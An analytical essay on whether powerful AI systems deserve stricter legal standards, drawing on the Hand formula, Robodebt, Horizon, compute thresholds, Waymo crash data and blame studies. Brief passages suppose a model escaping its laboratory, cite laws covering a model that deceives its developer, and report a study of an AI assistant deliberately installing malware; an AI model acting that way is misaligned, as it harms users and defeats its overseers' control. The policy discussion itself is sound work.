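The dosing example shows how strong this objection is. If ChatGPT gave 400 wrong doses a day and one in 1,000 affected parents reported the error, its developer would get the first report after about two and a half days. If the same questions went to 1,000 separate programs, each with the same error rate but its own fault, each program would give a wrong dose only every two and a half days, and its maker would wait nearly seven years for the first report. In both cases, an average of 1,000 children would get a wrong dose before anyone reported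 a given fault, but the separate programs would have 1,000 such faults between them.

So sharing is a large advantage for finding errors, but only if people notice the errors and their reports reach someone who can connect them. If parents don't recognise a wrong dose, or complain only to the companies whose products are built on the model, the developer may learn very little from its enormous number of users.

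Reach also increases the harm done by each day of delay. If the repair takes a month, ChatGPT gives another 12,000 wrong doses, while the hobbyist's program has about a 1.5% chance of giving even one. The hobbyist can reasonably wait until the weekend to fix the fault, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users needs staff on call and a way to switch the function off.

Some shared errors are hard to repair. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes two sources of failure. Some errors come from chance in the training process, so training several models on the same data can produce at least one that gets the case right. Others come from gaps in the data. If the data contain nobody from some small group of qualified applicants, every model trained on them may reject that group, and retraining won't help until someone collects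 new examples. A medical equivalent would be data that include no children with a rare condition that changes the safe dose. Because few children have the condition, few parents will report errors.

Repairing an error also doesn't help people it has already harmed, or those who still have a written copy of the wrong answer. Someone has to tell them, as with the claimants whose income the welfare score had counted twice. Being able to repair a shared error centrally is therefore a good reason to let one system serve so many people, but only if its developer watches for errors, fixes them quickly and warns those who relied on the old answers.

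## The case for one standard for all systems

According to the argument from reach, OpenAI should do far more testing than a hobbyist before its system recommends doses. Supporters of a single standard can accept nearly all of that argument, but they see no need for a separate standard for powerful systems. They think a system's power should count only when it changes how much harm an error can do or what people use the system for.

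### Equal victims

A child given ten times the right dose of fever medicine is just as ill whether the dose came from a hobbyist's program or from ChatGPT. The parents may not know which kind of program they used, since the hobbyist's may be a rented model under a new name. It would be hard to justify to them a law that gave them a claim in one case but not the other. Beccaria wanted to measure crimes by the injury they did, and the argument for a single standard applies much the same idea from the victim's side.

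The argument works best against laws that apply only to the most powerful models, because those laws don't protect people from errors in a benefits agency's spreadsheet. It doesn't show that every developer should have to take the same precautions. If the hobbyist did everything that someone with fifty users could reasonably do, while OpenAI ignored its own test results, only OpenAI would be at fault, even though both children suffered the same harm. Equal harm is a good reason to give both families the same help and right to learn about the error, but a weak reason to require the same amount of testing.

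A rule based on use also has to identify the use, which is difficult for a general-purpose model. ChatGPT answers questions about doses, tax returns and house wiring, and users don't have to declare a purpose first. A supporter of the single standard could reply that the developer should meet the rule for every use it can foresee. This covers medicine, since OpenAI publishes the number of health questions it receives, but it doesn't cover uses that nobody expected. And a developer that has to satisfy the rules for medicine, tax and wiring together faces something close to a special standard for general-purpose models.

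### The Hand formula

Negligence law already demands more care when more is at stake. The best-known statement of this is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a ruling by the Second Circuit, an American appeals court. In January 1944 the barge Anna C was tied up in New York harbour with a cargo of flour when two men from a tug adjusted its lines badly. It broke away, drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank. The tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee in charge of the barge had left 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

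The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. Judge Learned Hand wrote that no general rule could settle when a barge needs someone aboard, because the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability that she will break away (P), the size of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P·L

Hand explained that the danger is greater in a storm, or in a crowded harbour where tugs constantly move barges. He also took seriously the burden of keeping someone aboard, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking, and the two companies responsible for the badly adjusted lines bore the rest.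 By the same logic, a hospital that runs a dosing chatbot without a pharmacist watching it might bear part of the loss from a fault in the developer's model.

The same formula gives very different results for the two dosing programs. Suppose a tenfold overdose does £10,000 of harm on average, and a second check would prevent every such overdose. ChatGPT's 400 wrong doses a day would cause about £1.5 billion of harm a year, and the hobbyist's program about £1,800. If the check cost £1 million a year, OpenAI would be negligent not to install it, but the hobbyist would not be. At £500 a year, both would be negligent without it. The earlier calculation of how much care is worth its cost essentially applies this test to each extra pound spent.

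Critics of the single standard object that some errors happen before a system has any users, so a rule based on use doesn't cover them. A model might escape from its developer's laboratory, or a thief might take its weights. But the Anna C was only tied to a pier, and her owner still had to guard against the damage she might do if she came loose. A court could treat a model in a laboratory the same way. P would be harder to estimate for a model than for a barge, because people who worked in the harbour had seen many barges break away. Experience with escaping models is short, and the companies hold most of the details.

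### Simple software in powerful offices

Supporters of the single standard also argue, with good evidence, that capability is a poor guide to harm. The programs involved in four of the worst software scandals in recent decades were much less capable than a modern chatbot.

Australia's Robodebt system ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the software spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would calculate her income as A$500 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden income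 throughout her time on benefits.

On this basis the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average debt was about A$4,070. Even if only one debt in ten had been wrong, a check costing less than about A$400 a case would have passed Hand's test, without counting the distress. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year manually. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the automated system was sending 20,000 notices a week soon after September 2016.

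Government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. By January 2017 the press was widely reporting false debts, but ministers and officials defended the system for nearly three more years. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the Royal Commission found that the department dealt with the individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. Two legal challenges in the Federal Court, Masterton and Amato, forced the government to stop in 2019.

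The judge who approved a Robodebt class action settlement in 2021 thought a "stuff-up" was a more likely explanation than a conspiracy. But Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. One had misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and the other had misled officials preparing the cabinet submission in 2015, according to the MP Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026.

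Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records. When they differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If claimants didn't reply within about ten days, or gave certain answers, the system could issue a fraud finding without any human involvement. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

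The agency stopped these automatic findings in 2015, after claimants sued in federal court, but it didn't acknowledge the full scale of the problem until 2017. It then reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud findings and found that more than 40,000 were wrong. It reversed 85% of the roughly 40,000 that the software had made alone, and even 44% of those in which staff had taken some part. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that victims could sue the state for damages under its constitution, and the state later settled for $20 million.

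The UK Post Office's Horizon system was accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. It recorded sales and cash in local branches and made no judgments about people, but its bugs could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The official inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result.

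The Post Office insisted for nearly twenty years that Horizon was reliable. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports that the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that senior staff "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Many subpostmasters were told that nobody else was having trouble. The bugs were exposed only after 555 of them sued, in a High Court judgment of December 2019.

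The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved the most advanced software of the four, a model that learned from past cases to score claims by risk. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality as one of the model's indicators. But officials used the model only to select claims for investigation, and much of the damage came from how officials and courts interpreted the law. Under their interpretation, a small paperwork mistake could cost a family its benefit for the whole year, often tens of thousands of euros.

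The tax authority stopped payments to one large group of families in 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised this and an internal legal adviser recommended compensation, but the government didn't apologise until 2019. A lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament exposed the case through persistent work. A parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

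Of the four systems, Robodebt harmed the most people, and it did little more than divide a number by the fortnights in a year. A rule with a capability threshold would have missed some terrible errors in these scandals. A rule based on leverage would have covered them, because all four systems had great authority and effects that were hard to undo. The evidence therefore counts against basing stricter standards on capability and tends to support basing them on leverage. It can't show that weak software is usually as dangerous as strong software, because there are only four cases and few governments were giving strong models this kind of work at the time.

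The Robodebt and Michigan cases also weaken the claim that negligence law is enough. In the Robodebt case, the judge called the negligence claims weak and doubted that the government owed the victims a duty of care. The victims had good prospects of recovering their money under a different branch of law, because the government had no right to keep it. The Michigan claimants had to rely on the state constitution. Both systems would clearly have been negligent under Hand's formula, but the formula is of little use to people who can't get a court to apply it. Supporters of the single standard would do better to argue that the law should apply one rule to everyone than that it already does.

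The Royal Commission's proposals show what such a rule might look like for disclosure. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Commission recommended that departments tell people when they use automated decision-making, explain in plain language how it works, and open their algorithms to independent experts. None of this depends on how advanced the software is. Progress has been slow. According to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, warned of another Robodebt in November 2026. One of its examples was a tool that often underestimates how much home care older people need, and assessors aren't allowed to correct the tool's results.

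### Training compute as a warning line

Lawmakers usually identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and American laws on frontier models set the threshold at 10^26. Training compute is only a guide to capability, so if capability is a poor guide to harm, compute is an even less direct one.

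The computer scientist Sara Hooker made an early version of this criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that nobody had justified setting thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and that small models were overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Llama trained on more text, which takes more compute, but by a standard approximation its training still used less than a fifth as much compute as Falcon's (about 7 × 10^23 operations, compared with about 4 × 10^24).

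Hooker recommended a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new models, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone. She also argued that governments should be open about which risks they assign their scarce technical staff to, since the thresholds at the time covered almost none of the models in use.

That last objection is becoming weaker and the opposite one stronger, because a fixed threshold that once covered almost no models could soon cover more than regulators can examine closely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

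A model can also become more capable without crossing the threshold. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a developer can let a finished model do more computation on each question, which might raise a model below the threshold to the level of one above it. Ord doubts, however, that a model at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, could make good use of 100,000 times as much computation per question. He suggests that the law could also cover models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from long computation. But *Beyond Training* (September 2026) still found no regime that attached any obligation to computation after training.

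A developer can also get around the compute count by training a small model on a large one's answers. This technique, called distillation, gives the small model abilities that its own compute figure doesn't reflect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators rely on the figures developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them.

These weaknesses matter most if cheap models catch up quickly, and they seem to. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. Benchmark scores may overstate small models' abilities, so the real gap could be longer. Still, a capability dangerous enough to justify special rules when it first appears in a giant model may be running on home computers about a year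 later, quite possibly in a model below the threshold for those rules.

Defenders of thresholds mostly concede that compute is a crude measure, but they reply that regulators need something they can apply in advance. Regulators can count a model's users and courts can assess injuries only after the fact, but a developer knows before training begins roughly how much computation it will use. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), therefore treat the threshold as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Testing each model's abilities would be more direct, but such tests can't detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

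The speed with which cheaper models catch up also lends a little support to stricter standards for the most powerful systems. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) used an economic model to argue that the developers who spend most on compute will usually reach a new capability first, and others will get it later. If so, examining the largest models gives regulators some warning of what smaller ones will soon be able to do. By Epoch's estimate, that warning might be about a year. This gives people time to prepare defences, but it is a poor basis for permanent duties, because the cheaper models that arrive later can do the same things without being subject to those duties.

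The number of users would be a better measure of reach, at least after release. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that usage statistics can measure risk well but may be hard to collect. Collecting them is much easier when a model runs on its developer's servers, as ChatGPT does, than when anyone can download it. A sensible law could use compute to decide which models to examine before release, and reach and authority to decide what obligations their developers have afterwards. These tests would cover Robodebt only if they also applied to software that nobody would call AI.

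### Whether the dispute is only about words

One side says that ChatGPT should meet a stricter standard than the hobbyist's program. The other says that the same formula applies to both, but requires more precautions from ChatGPT because the inputs are different. These may seem like the same rule, and the way to find out whether the two sides really disagree is to look for a case they would decide differently.

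Suppose two agencies decide welfare claims, one with a simple score and the other with a frontier model. The two systems handle the same number of claims, make the same errors equally often with the same consequences, and cost the same to improve. Under Hand's formula, both agencies must take the same precautions. Someone who wants stricter standards for high-leverage systems should agree, because the errors have the same effect on the world. Only someone who thinks capability matters in itself would ask more of the second agency, and it is hard to see what the extra precautions would achieve. So once both sides know how likely the errors are, how much harm they do and what preventing them would cost, their dispute over the standard of care is mostly about words.

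The dispute is real when the inputs to Hand's formula are unknown. Suppose a developer has trained a model more capable than any before it and is using it only internally. Nobody can say whether the yearly chance of a serious escape is one in ten or one in 100,000. If an escape would do £1 billion of harm, the formula would justify spending up to £100 million a year on precautions at the higher chance, but only £10,000 at the lower. Acton's presumption against the powerful would put the burden on the developer to show that the chance is small. A strict supporter of the single standard would treat the model like any other software until there was evidence of danger. The presumption seems better here, because waiting for evidence could mean waiting until an escape had already done the harm.

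Disclosure is another real difference, since Hand's formula doesn't determine whom a developer should tell about an error. Treating victims equally means telling every family that received a wrong dose, whichever program they used. But when many products share a faulty model, as the school's tutor and the hospital's chatbot did, their deployers also need to hear about the error before it harms anyone. The hobbyist can meet the same duty by writing to a few dozen people. Reach is again an input, but here it changes who must be told as well as how much effort is required.

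Even a choice of wording can influence what a law covers. Lawmakers who want to regulate "powerful AI" may use a compute threshold, while those who promise the same rule for everyone may allow every system the same error rate per answer, however many people use it.

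## The case for judging a system against its alternative

Suppose a regulator orders OpenAI to halve the rate at which ChatGPT gives wrong doses, and OpenAI complies by making ChatGPT ask more questions and refuse doubtful cases. If every parent keeps using it, the 400 wrong doses a day in the earlier example fall to 200. But a parent with a feverish child may turn to a less careful program instead. If that program is wrong ten times as often as ChatGPT used to be, the order increases the total number of wrong doses once more than about 5% of parents switch.

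Supporters of judging a system against its alternative argue that extra demands on the best systems can leave people with worse ones, either by driving users away or by keeping a better system off the market.

### The price of delay

Suppose an agency handles 10 million cases a year and gets 3% of them wrong, which is 300,000 errors. A new system would get 1% wrong, or 100,000, but the regulator insists on 0.5%, or 50,000. Each year the agency waits for a system that meets that target, it makes 200,000 errors that the new system would have avoided. Once in use, the improved system avoids 50,000 more errors a year than the new system would have, so it must stay in use for four years to make up for one year of delay.

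If the present error rate is e₀, the new system's rate is e₁ and the required rate is e₂, the years of use needed for each year of delay are

(e₀ − e₁) / (e₁ − e₂)

The number of tasks cancels out of the ratio. This weakens the argument from reach, because if a system has a thousand times as many users, delaying it does a thousand times as much harm, just as its mistakes do. Waiting is hardest to justify when the improvement is small. If release had to wait for an error rate of 0.9%, each year of delay would take 20 years of use to make up for. If it had to wait for perfection, each year would take only two, although perfection would presumably take far longer to reach.

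The four-year figure assumes that the system would stay at 1% forever if the agency released it now. If the developer could reach 0.5% just as quickly with the system already in use, the delay would add 200,000 errors a year and prevent none, even if the system ran for decades, as many government systems do. But an agency may lose interest in improving a system once it is running, as Australia's ministers did with Robodebt. A regulator could deal with both problems by allowing release at 1% and setting a deadline for reaching 0.5%.

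The example also treats all errors as equally bad. If the new system's errors did three times as much harm on average as the old method's, switching early would gain nothing.

### Rare and irreversible errors

Now suppose that the new system also has a one in 100 chance each year of a failure as bad as 50 million ordinary errors, that the old method can't fail this way, and that another year of testing would remove the danger. On average, this risk adds the equivalent of 500,000 errors a year to the new system's 100,000 ordinary ones. The new system would then do twice as much harm on average as the old method, so it is better to wait.

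An agency probably wouldn't know about the one in 100 chance, because even a five-year trial would have a 95% chance of ending without the failure. The comparative view works well for common errors, which people can count, but badly for rare disasters, whose likelihood they mostly have to guess. Correlated errors make the problem worse, because one system that replaces thousands of clerks can fail in every office on the same day.

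Whether anyone can undo the damage matters a great deal. If a system wrongly stops welfare payments and the agency can restore them within the week, the agency can release the system, watch it closely and withdraw it if necessary. Withdrawing a system can't undo a fatal dose or the theft of a model.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of the comparative view because we have plenty of data on the alternative, human driving. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency NHTSA, noted that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how two RAND researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, tried to answer his question.

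In 2017 Kalra and Groves modelled what would happen if the law allowed self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or only once they were 75% or 90% safer. They found that allowing the cars earlier could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, and that waiting did not reduce deaths in the long run in any of their scenarios.

Such a one-sided result makes sense if cars keep improving once they are on the road, because waiting then does harm and brings hardly any benefit. The result also depends on the assumption that regulators can tell when a car is 10% safer, which nobody could do with much confidence in 2017.

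The evidence is now much better, at least for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did.

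The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has since made an independent check. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. They had 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher but the sample was small.

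These comparisons involve a good deal of judgement. Companies report nearly every crash, while people report only about half of theirs, so the IIHS researchers had to decide which of 736 crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and they settled on 22%. A stricter or looser standard would change the 68% figure, but only a very different one would remove Waymo's advantage.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. At the national rate of roughly one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would cause less than one death in 50 million miles. Waymo's own later figures, reported by EVwire, cover more than 220 million miles up to March 2026 and show 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, about three instead of 48. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but it doesn't rule out a rare software fault that affects the whole fleet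 at once.

Comparing Waymo with average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or half asleep, doesn't show how much a city benefits from allowing the cars. That depends on how many passengers would drive home drunk if the city banned Waymo, and how many would take a bus or a taxi with a sober driver.

American law already treats automated and human drivers differently when they crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report serious crashes within five days of learning about them. This applies if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian or cyclist was hit. For fully automated driving, the order also requires monthly reports of lesser crashes, generally those with more than $1,000 of property damage.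 NHTSA publishes most of the information, and a company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day. A human driver who hits a cyclist may have to tell the police but doesn't have to report it to NHTSA.

### A double standard for machines

Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of double standard in relation to explanations. Zerilli and co-authors oppose it in their 2019 paper. They point out that a loan officer who rejects an applicant gives ordinary reasons, such as the applicant's debts, and doesn't describe what happened in the officer's brain. The officer may not even know the real reason, which might have been the applicant's clothes. Yet some proposals would require AI systems to expose their inner workings. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords wanted to let regulators require more transparent systems in fields such as medicine, even if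 those systems were less accurate. Zerilli and co-authors support a right to an explanation, but they think ordinary reasons should be enough from a machine if they are enough from a person. A stricter rule could keep accurate systems out of the fields where they would help most.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misread the plane's angle, and the stability software pushed the nose down. An explanation in terms of ordinary reasons might say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. That would be accurate but nearly useless, because investigators needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Engineers can find and remove such a flaw, but they can't redesign a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people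 more responsible for how machines decide, and so gives them a reason to demand more from machines. They accept that a large enough loss, such as giving up a much more accurate system, could outweigh that reason.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that AI systems may be as transparent as people, but argues that what remains hidden in them is more dangerous. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much alike in everyone, so people have a fair idea of how others go wrong. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. A biased loan officer is usually biased in familiar ways, while a program may discriminate in a new way that nobody thinks to look for. Hill adds that greater wariness of AI isn't a double standard, because he would be just as wary of humans whose minds were as varied and unfamiliar.

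Hill's argument is persuasive for new models, but it justifies requiring tests more than requiring explanations. As he says, a plausible explanation could hide an unfamiliar fault. His argument also applies better to a large neural network than to Robodebt, whose method anyone could have checked with a calculator.

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley argues for holding machines to higher standards because people can monitor and correct them so thoroughly. A Waymo car carries cameras and its owner's name, and engineers can rewrite its software after a single accident. It would be monstrous to monitor and alter a human driver this way. Masley estimates that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals per mile as Waymo's cars do, often without stopping. Yet when a Waymo killed one cat in San Francisco, there was a public outcry. He wants to keep the higher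 standards, as long as people recognize that the machines may already be doing better than human drivers.

His point works less well for a chatbot, because no one else sees it give a wrong dose in a private conversation. But together with Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument, it suggests a sensible rule, which is to demand more from machines where this takes little effort, as with keeping logs, and to be much more cautious about demands that would keep a better system out of use.

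It might sometimes be right to hold machines to a lower standard than people. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, argue that a hospital could reasonably use a slightly less accurate system if it is much cheaper or faster. The savings could pay for other treatment, and for some diseases a slightly less reliable early diagnosis is better than a late one. They compare the system with the best human who is "reasonably available", which seems right, because a parent at midnight can't consult the world's best paediatrician or a pharmacist whose shop is shut.

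Mainz and colleagues recognise a fairness problem, since the people who gain from the savings may not be the ones who bear the extra risk. A hospital that misses a few more stomach cancers to treat more broken ankles has helped more patients, but many people would think it had wronged those whose cancers it missed.

Some decisions may not suit a comparison of error rates. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for that person can require a human to make the decision, even if a machine would decide correctly. This is plausible for a prison sentence, but less so for a child's dose of fever medicine, where the parent mainly wants the right amount.

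### Whom people blame

If people blamed machines more than humans for the same mistake, developers might face a stricter standard in practice, whatever the law required. The experiments don't consistently show that people blame machines more.

People sometimes blame a machine acting alone slightly more than a human who makes the same mistake. In two studies, reported in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) described driving mistakes to 198 and 317 people. Participants blamed the machine driver more overall, although the second study was inconclusive for simple situations. High expectations of machines don't seem to be the reason, because participants in that study thought the machine was more likely than the human to make a mistake.

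Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, found a similar gap in a much larger sample of 2,647 people. After a brief account of a crash, participants gave a self-driving car 64.0 out of 100 for blame and a human taxi driver 59.8. But they blamed the two about equally after reading whether the driver had intended the crash, could have foreseen it and had tried to prevent it. This suggests that a full account of an error may protect a developer from unfair blame, though the experiment used only one basic story. Participants still blamed the self-driving car's company (68.4) much more than the human driver's (34.8).

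When a human and a machine share control, people often blame the human more. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about cars in which one driver made a fatal mistake and the other failed to correct it. Participants rated the machine's blame at 68 out of 100 when the other driver was also a machine, but only 57 or 53, depending on the machine's role, when the other driver was human. The researchers worried that juries would be too lenient about faults in such cars, and suggested national safety rules instead. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reported four studies with 1,801 people, who held a person more responsible for a mistake when the person's partner was an AI than when it was another human.

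Other results also count against a general bias against machines. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies of how people respond to human and artificial partners that perform equally well. In the studies that measured responsibility, people attributed less of it to the artificial partner. In three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), people's judgments depended on whether someone had broken a norm, not on whether they were a human or a machine.

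Blaming the machine can also hurt the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. After being told that the system couldn't legally be at fault, participants had to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how one counts. In some American states, a victim who bears even a little of the fault gets no compensation, so a family could lose its claim because jurors shifted the AI's share of the blame to the victim.

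A machine's misconduct may also damage the reputation of other machines. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, told people about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work. In their second experiment, participants thought worse of AI systems in general when the assistant was an AI, but not of humans in general when it was a person. An honest mistake might do less damage than deliberate misconduct. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with Kalra and Groves's conclusion, because a few bad crashes by barely adequate cars could turn people against much better ones.

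### Whether weaker systems need more scrutiny

One can extend the comparative view to argue that weaker systems need more scrutiny than powerful ones, because their makers test them less and fewer people are watching. Cars provide some support. Many ordinary cars have Level 2 automation, which steers and brakes while a human stays ready to take over. IIHS warns that drivers get tired of supervising such systems and trust them too much. Yet NHTSA's order is more lenient with these systems than with driverless cars, and doesn't require monthly reports of their minor crashes. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, criticised the agency in 2025 for also dropping reports of Level 2 crashes in which the car needed towing but nothing more serious happened.

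Some driverless cars also can't be compared properly because their companies didn't publish their mileage. IIHS judged 50 crashes by Cruise cars and 10 by Zoox cars serious enough to report to the police, but without the mileage, outsiders couldn't work out how often either company's cars crashed. Waymo looks safe partly because it published the figures others needed to check.

However, missing figures aren't evidence of danger. Cruise's cars might have been better or worse than human drivers, and a Level 2 car has a person who can correct it. Nobody knows how these systems compare with the alternative, which is a good reason to scrutinize them more closely and collect the figures.

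A hobbyist's chatbot gets less testing and has fewer users to report its mistakes, so it may well be riskier for each person who uses it. But if the wrong answers of more accurate models are harder to recognise, as Zhu and colleagues' results suggest, a powerful system can need close attention even after extensive testing. A regulator with only one week would usually prevent more harm by examining ChatGPT than by examining the hobbyist's chatbot.

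The exception is a weak system used to make important decisions, such as Robodebt. When small programs run on the same rented model, testing it once could protect all their users. So it would be equally wrong to exempt weak systems or to give them extra scrutiny just because they are weak.

### Disclosure without delay

Someone who wants stricter standards can accept the calculation about delay and still ask for fuller disclosure. Demanding a lower error rate before release keeps the old method in use for longer, but a duty to report errors afterwards doesn't have to. The agency could start using the new system at a 1% error rate, avoid 200,000 errors a year, and publish the system's mistakes as they were found. NHTSA's order works this way, and Waymo has expanded to more than 4 million miles a week while subject to it.

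Judging a system against its alternative depends on disclosure, because nobody can compare the two without knowing how often each goes wrong. The American crash reports are only a partial model. NHTSA designed them mainly to find defects, and the IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records before they could compare anything. A better rule would require companies to report how much a system is used as well as how often it fails. A chatbot that gives 400 wrong doses a day has an error rate of 1 in 100,000 if 40 million people asked, but 1 in 10 if 4,000 did.

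Publishing an AI system's errors can itself cause harm. If newspapers report every Waymo crash and few of the crashes that people cause, some readers will choose to drive themselves and be less safe. Publishing the human crash rate next to Waymo's would help, but it wouldn't settle whether disclosure reduces harm overall.

Disclosure after release also doesn't help with errors that nobody can undo. If a model escapes, a report filed five days later won't bring it back. A regulator worried about such failures would still have to require precautions in advance and accept that some of the delay they cause might prove unnecessary.

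## What the law and company practice now require to be disclosed

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report some failures, but none of these laws limits how often a model may be wrong. Developers whose models all fall below the threshold don't have to report anything, which goes further than many supporters of stricter standards for powerful systems would. But the laws require very little reporting. If ChatGPT recommended ten times the right dose of fever medicine for 400 children a day, none of the three state laws would require OpenAI to report it.

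### Four sets of rules

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
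| Threshold | 10^26 training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer and so raises that risk | Closely similar | Closely similar | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
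| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Does the public see the report? | No, only officials do | No, only officials do | It goes to the state | No, only officials do |

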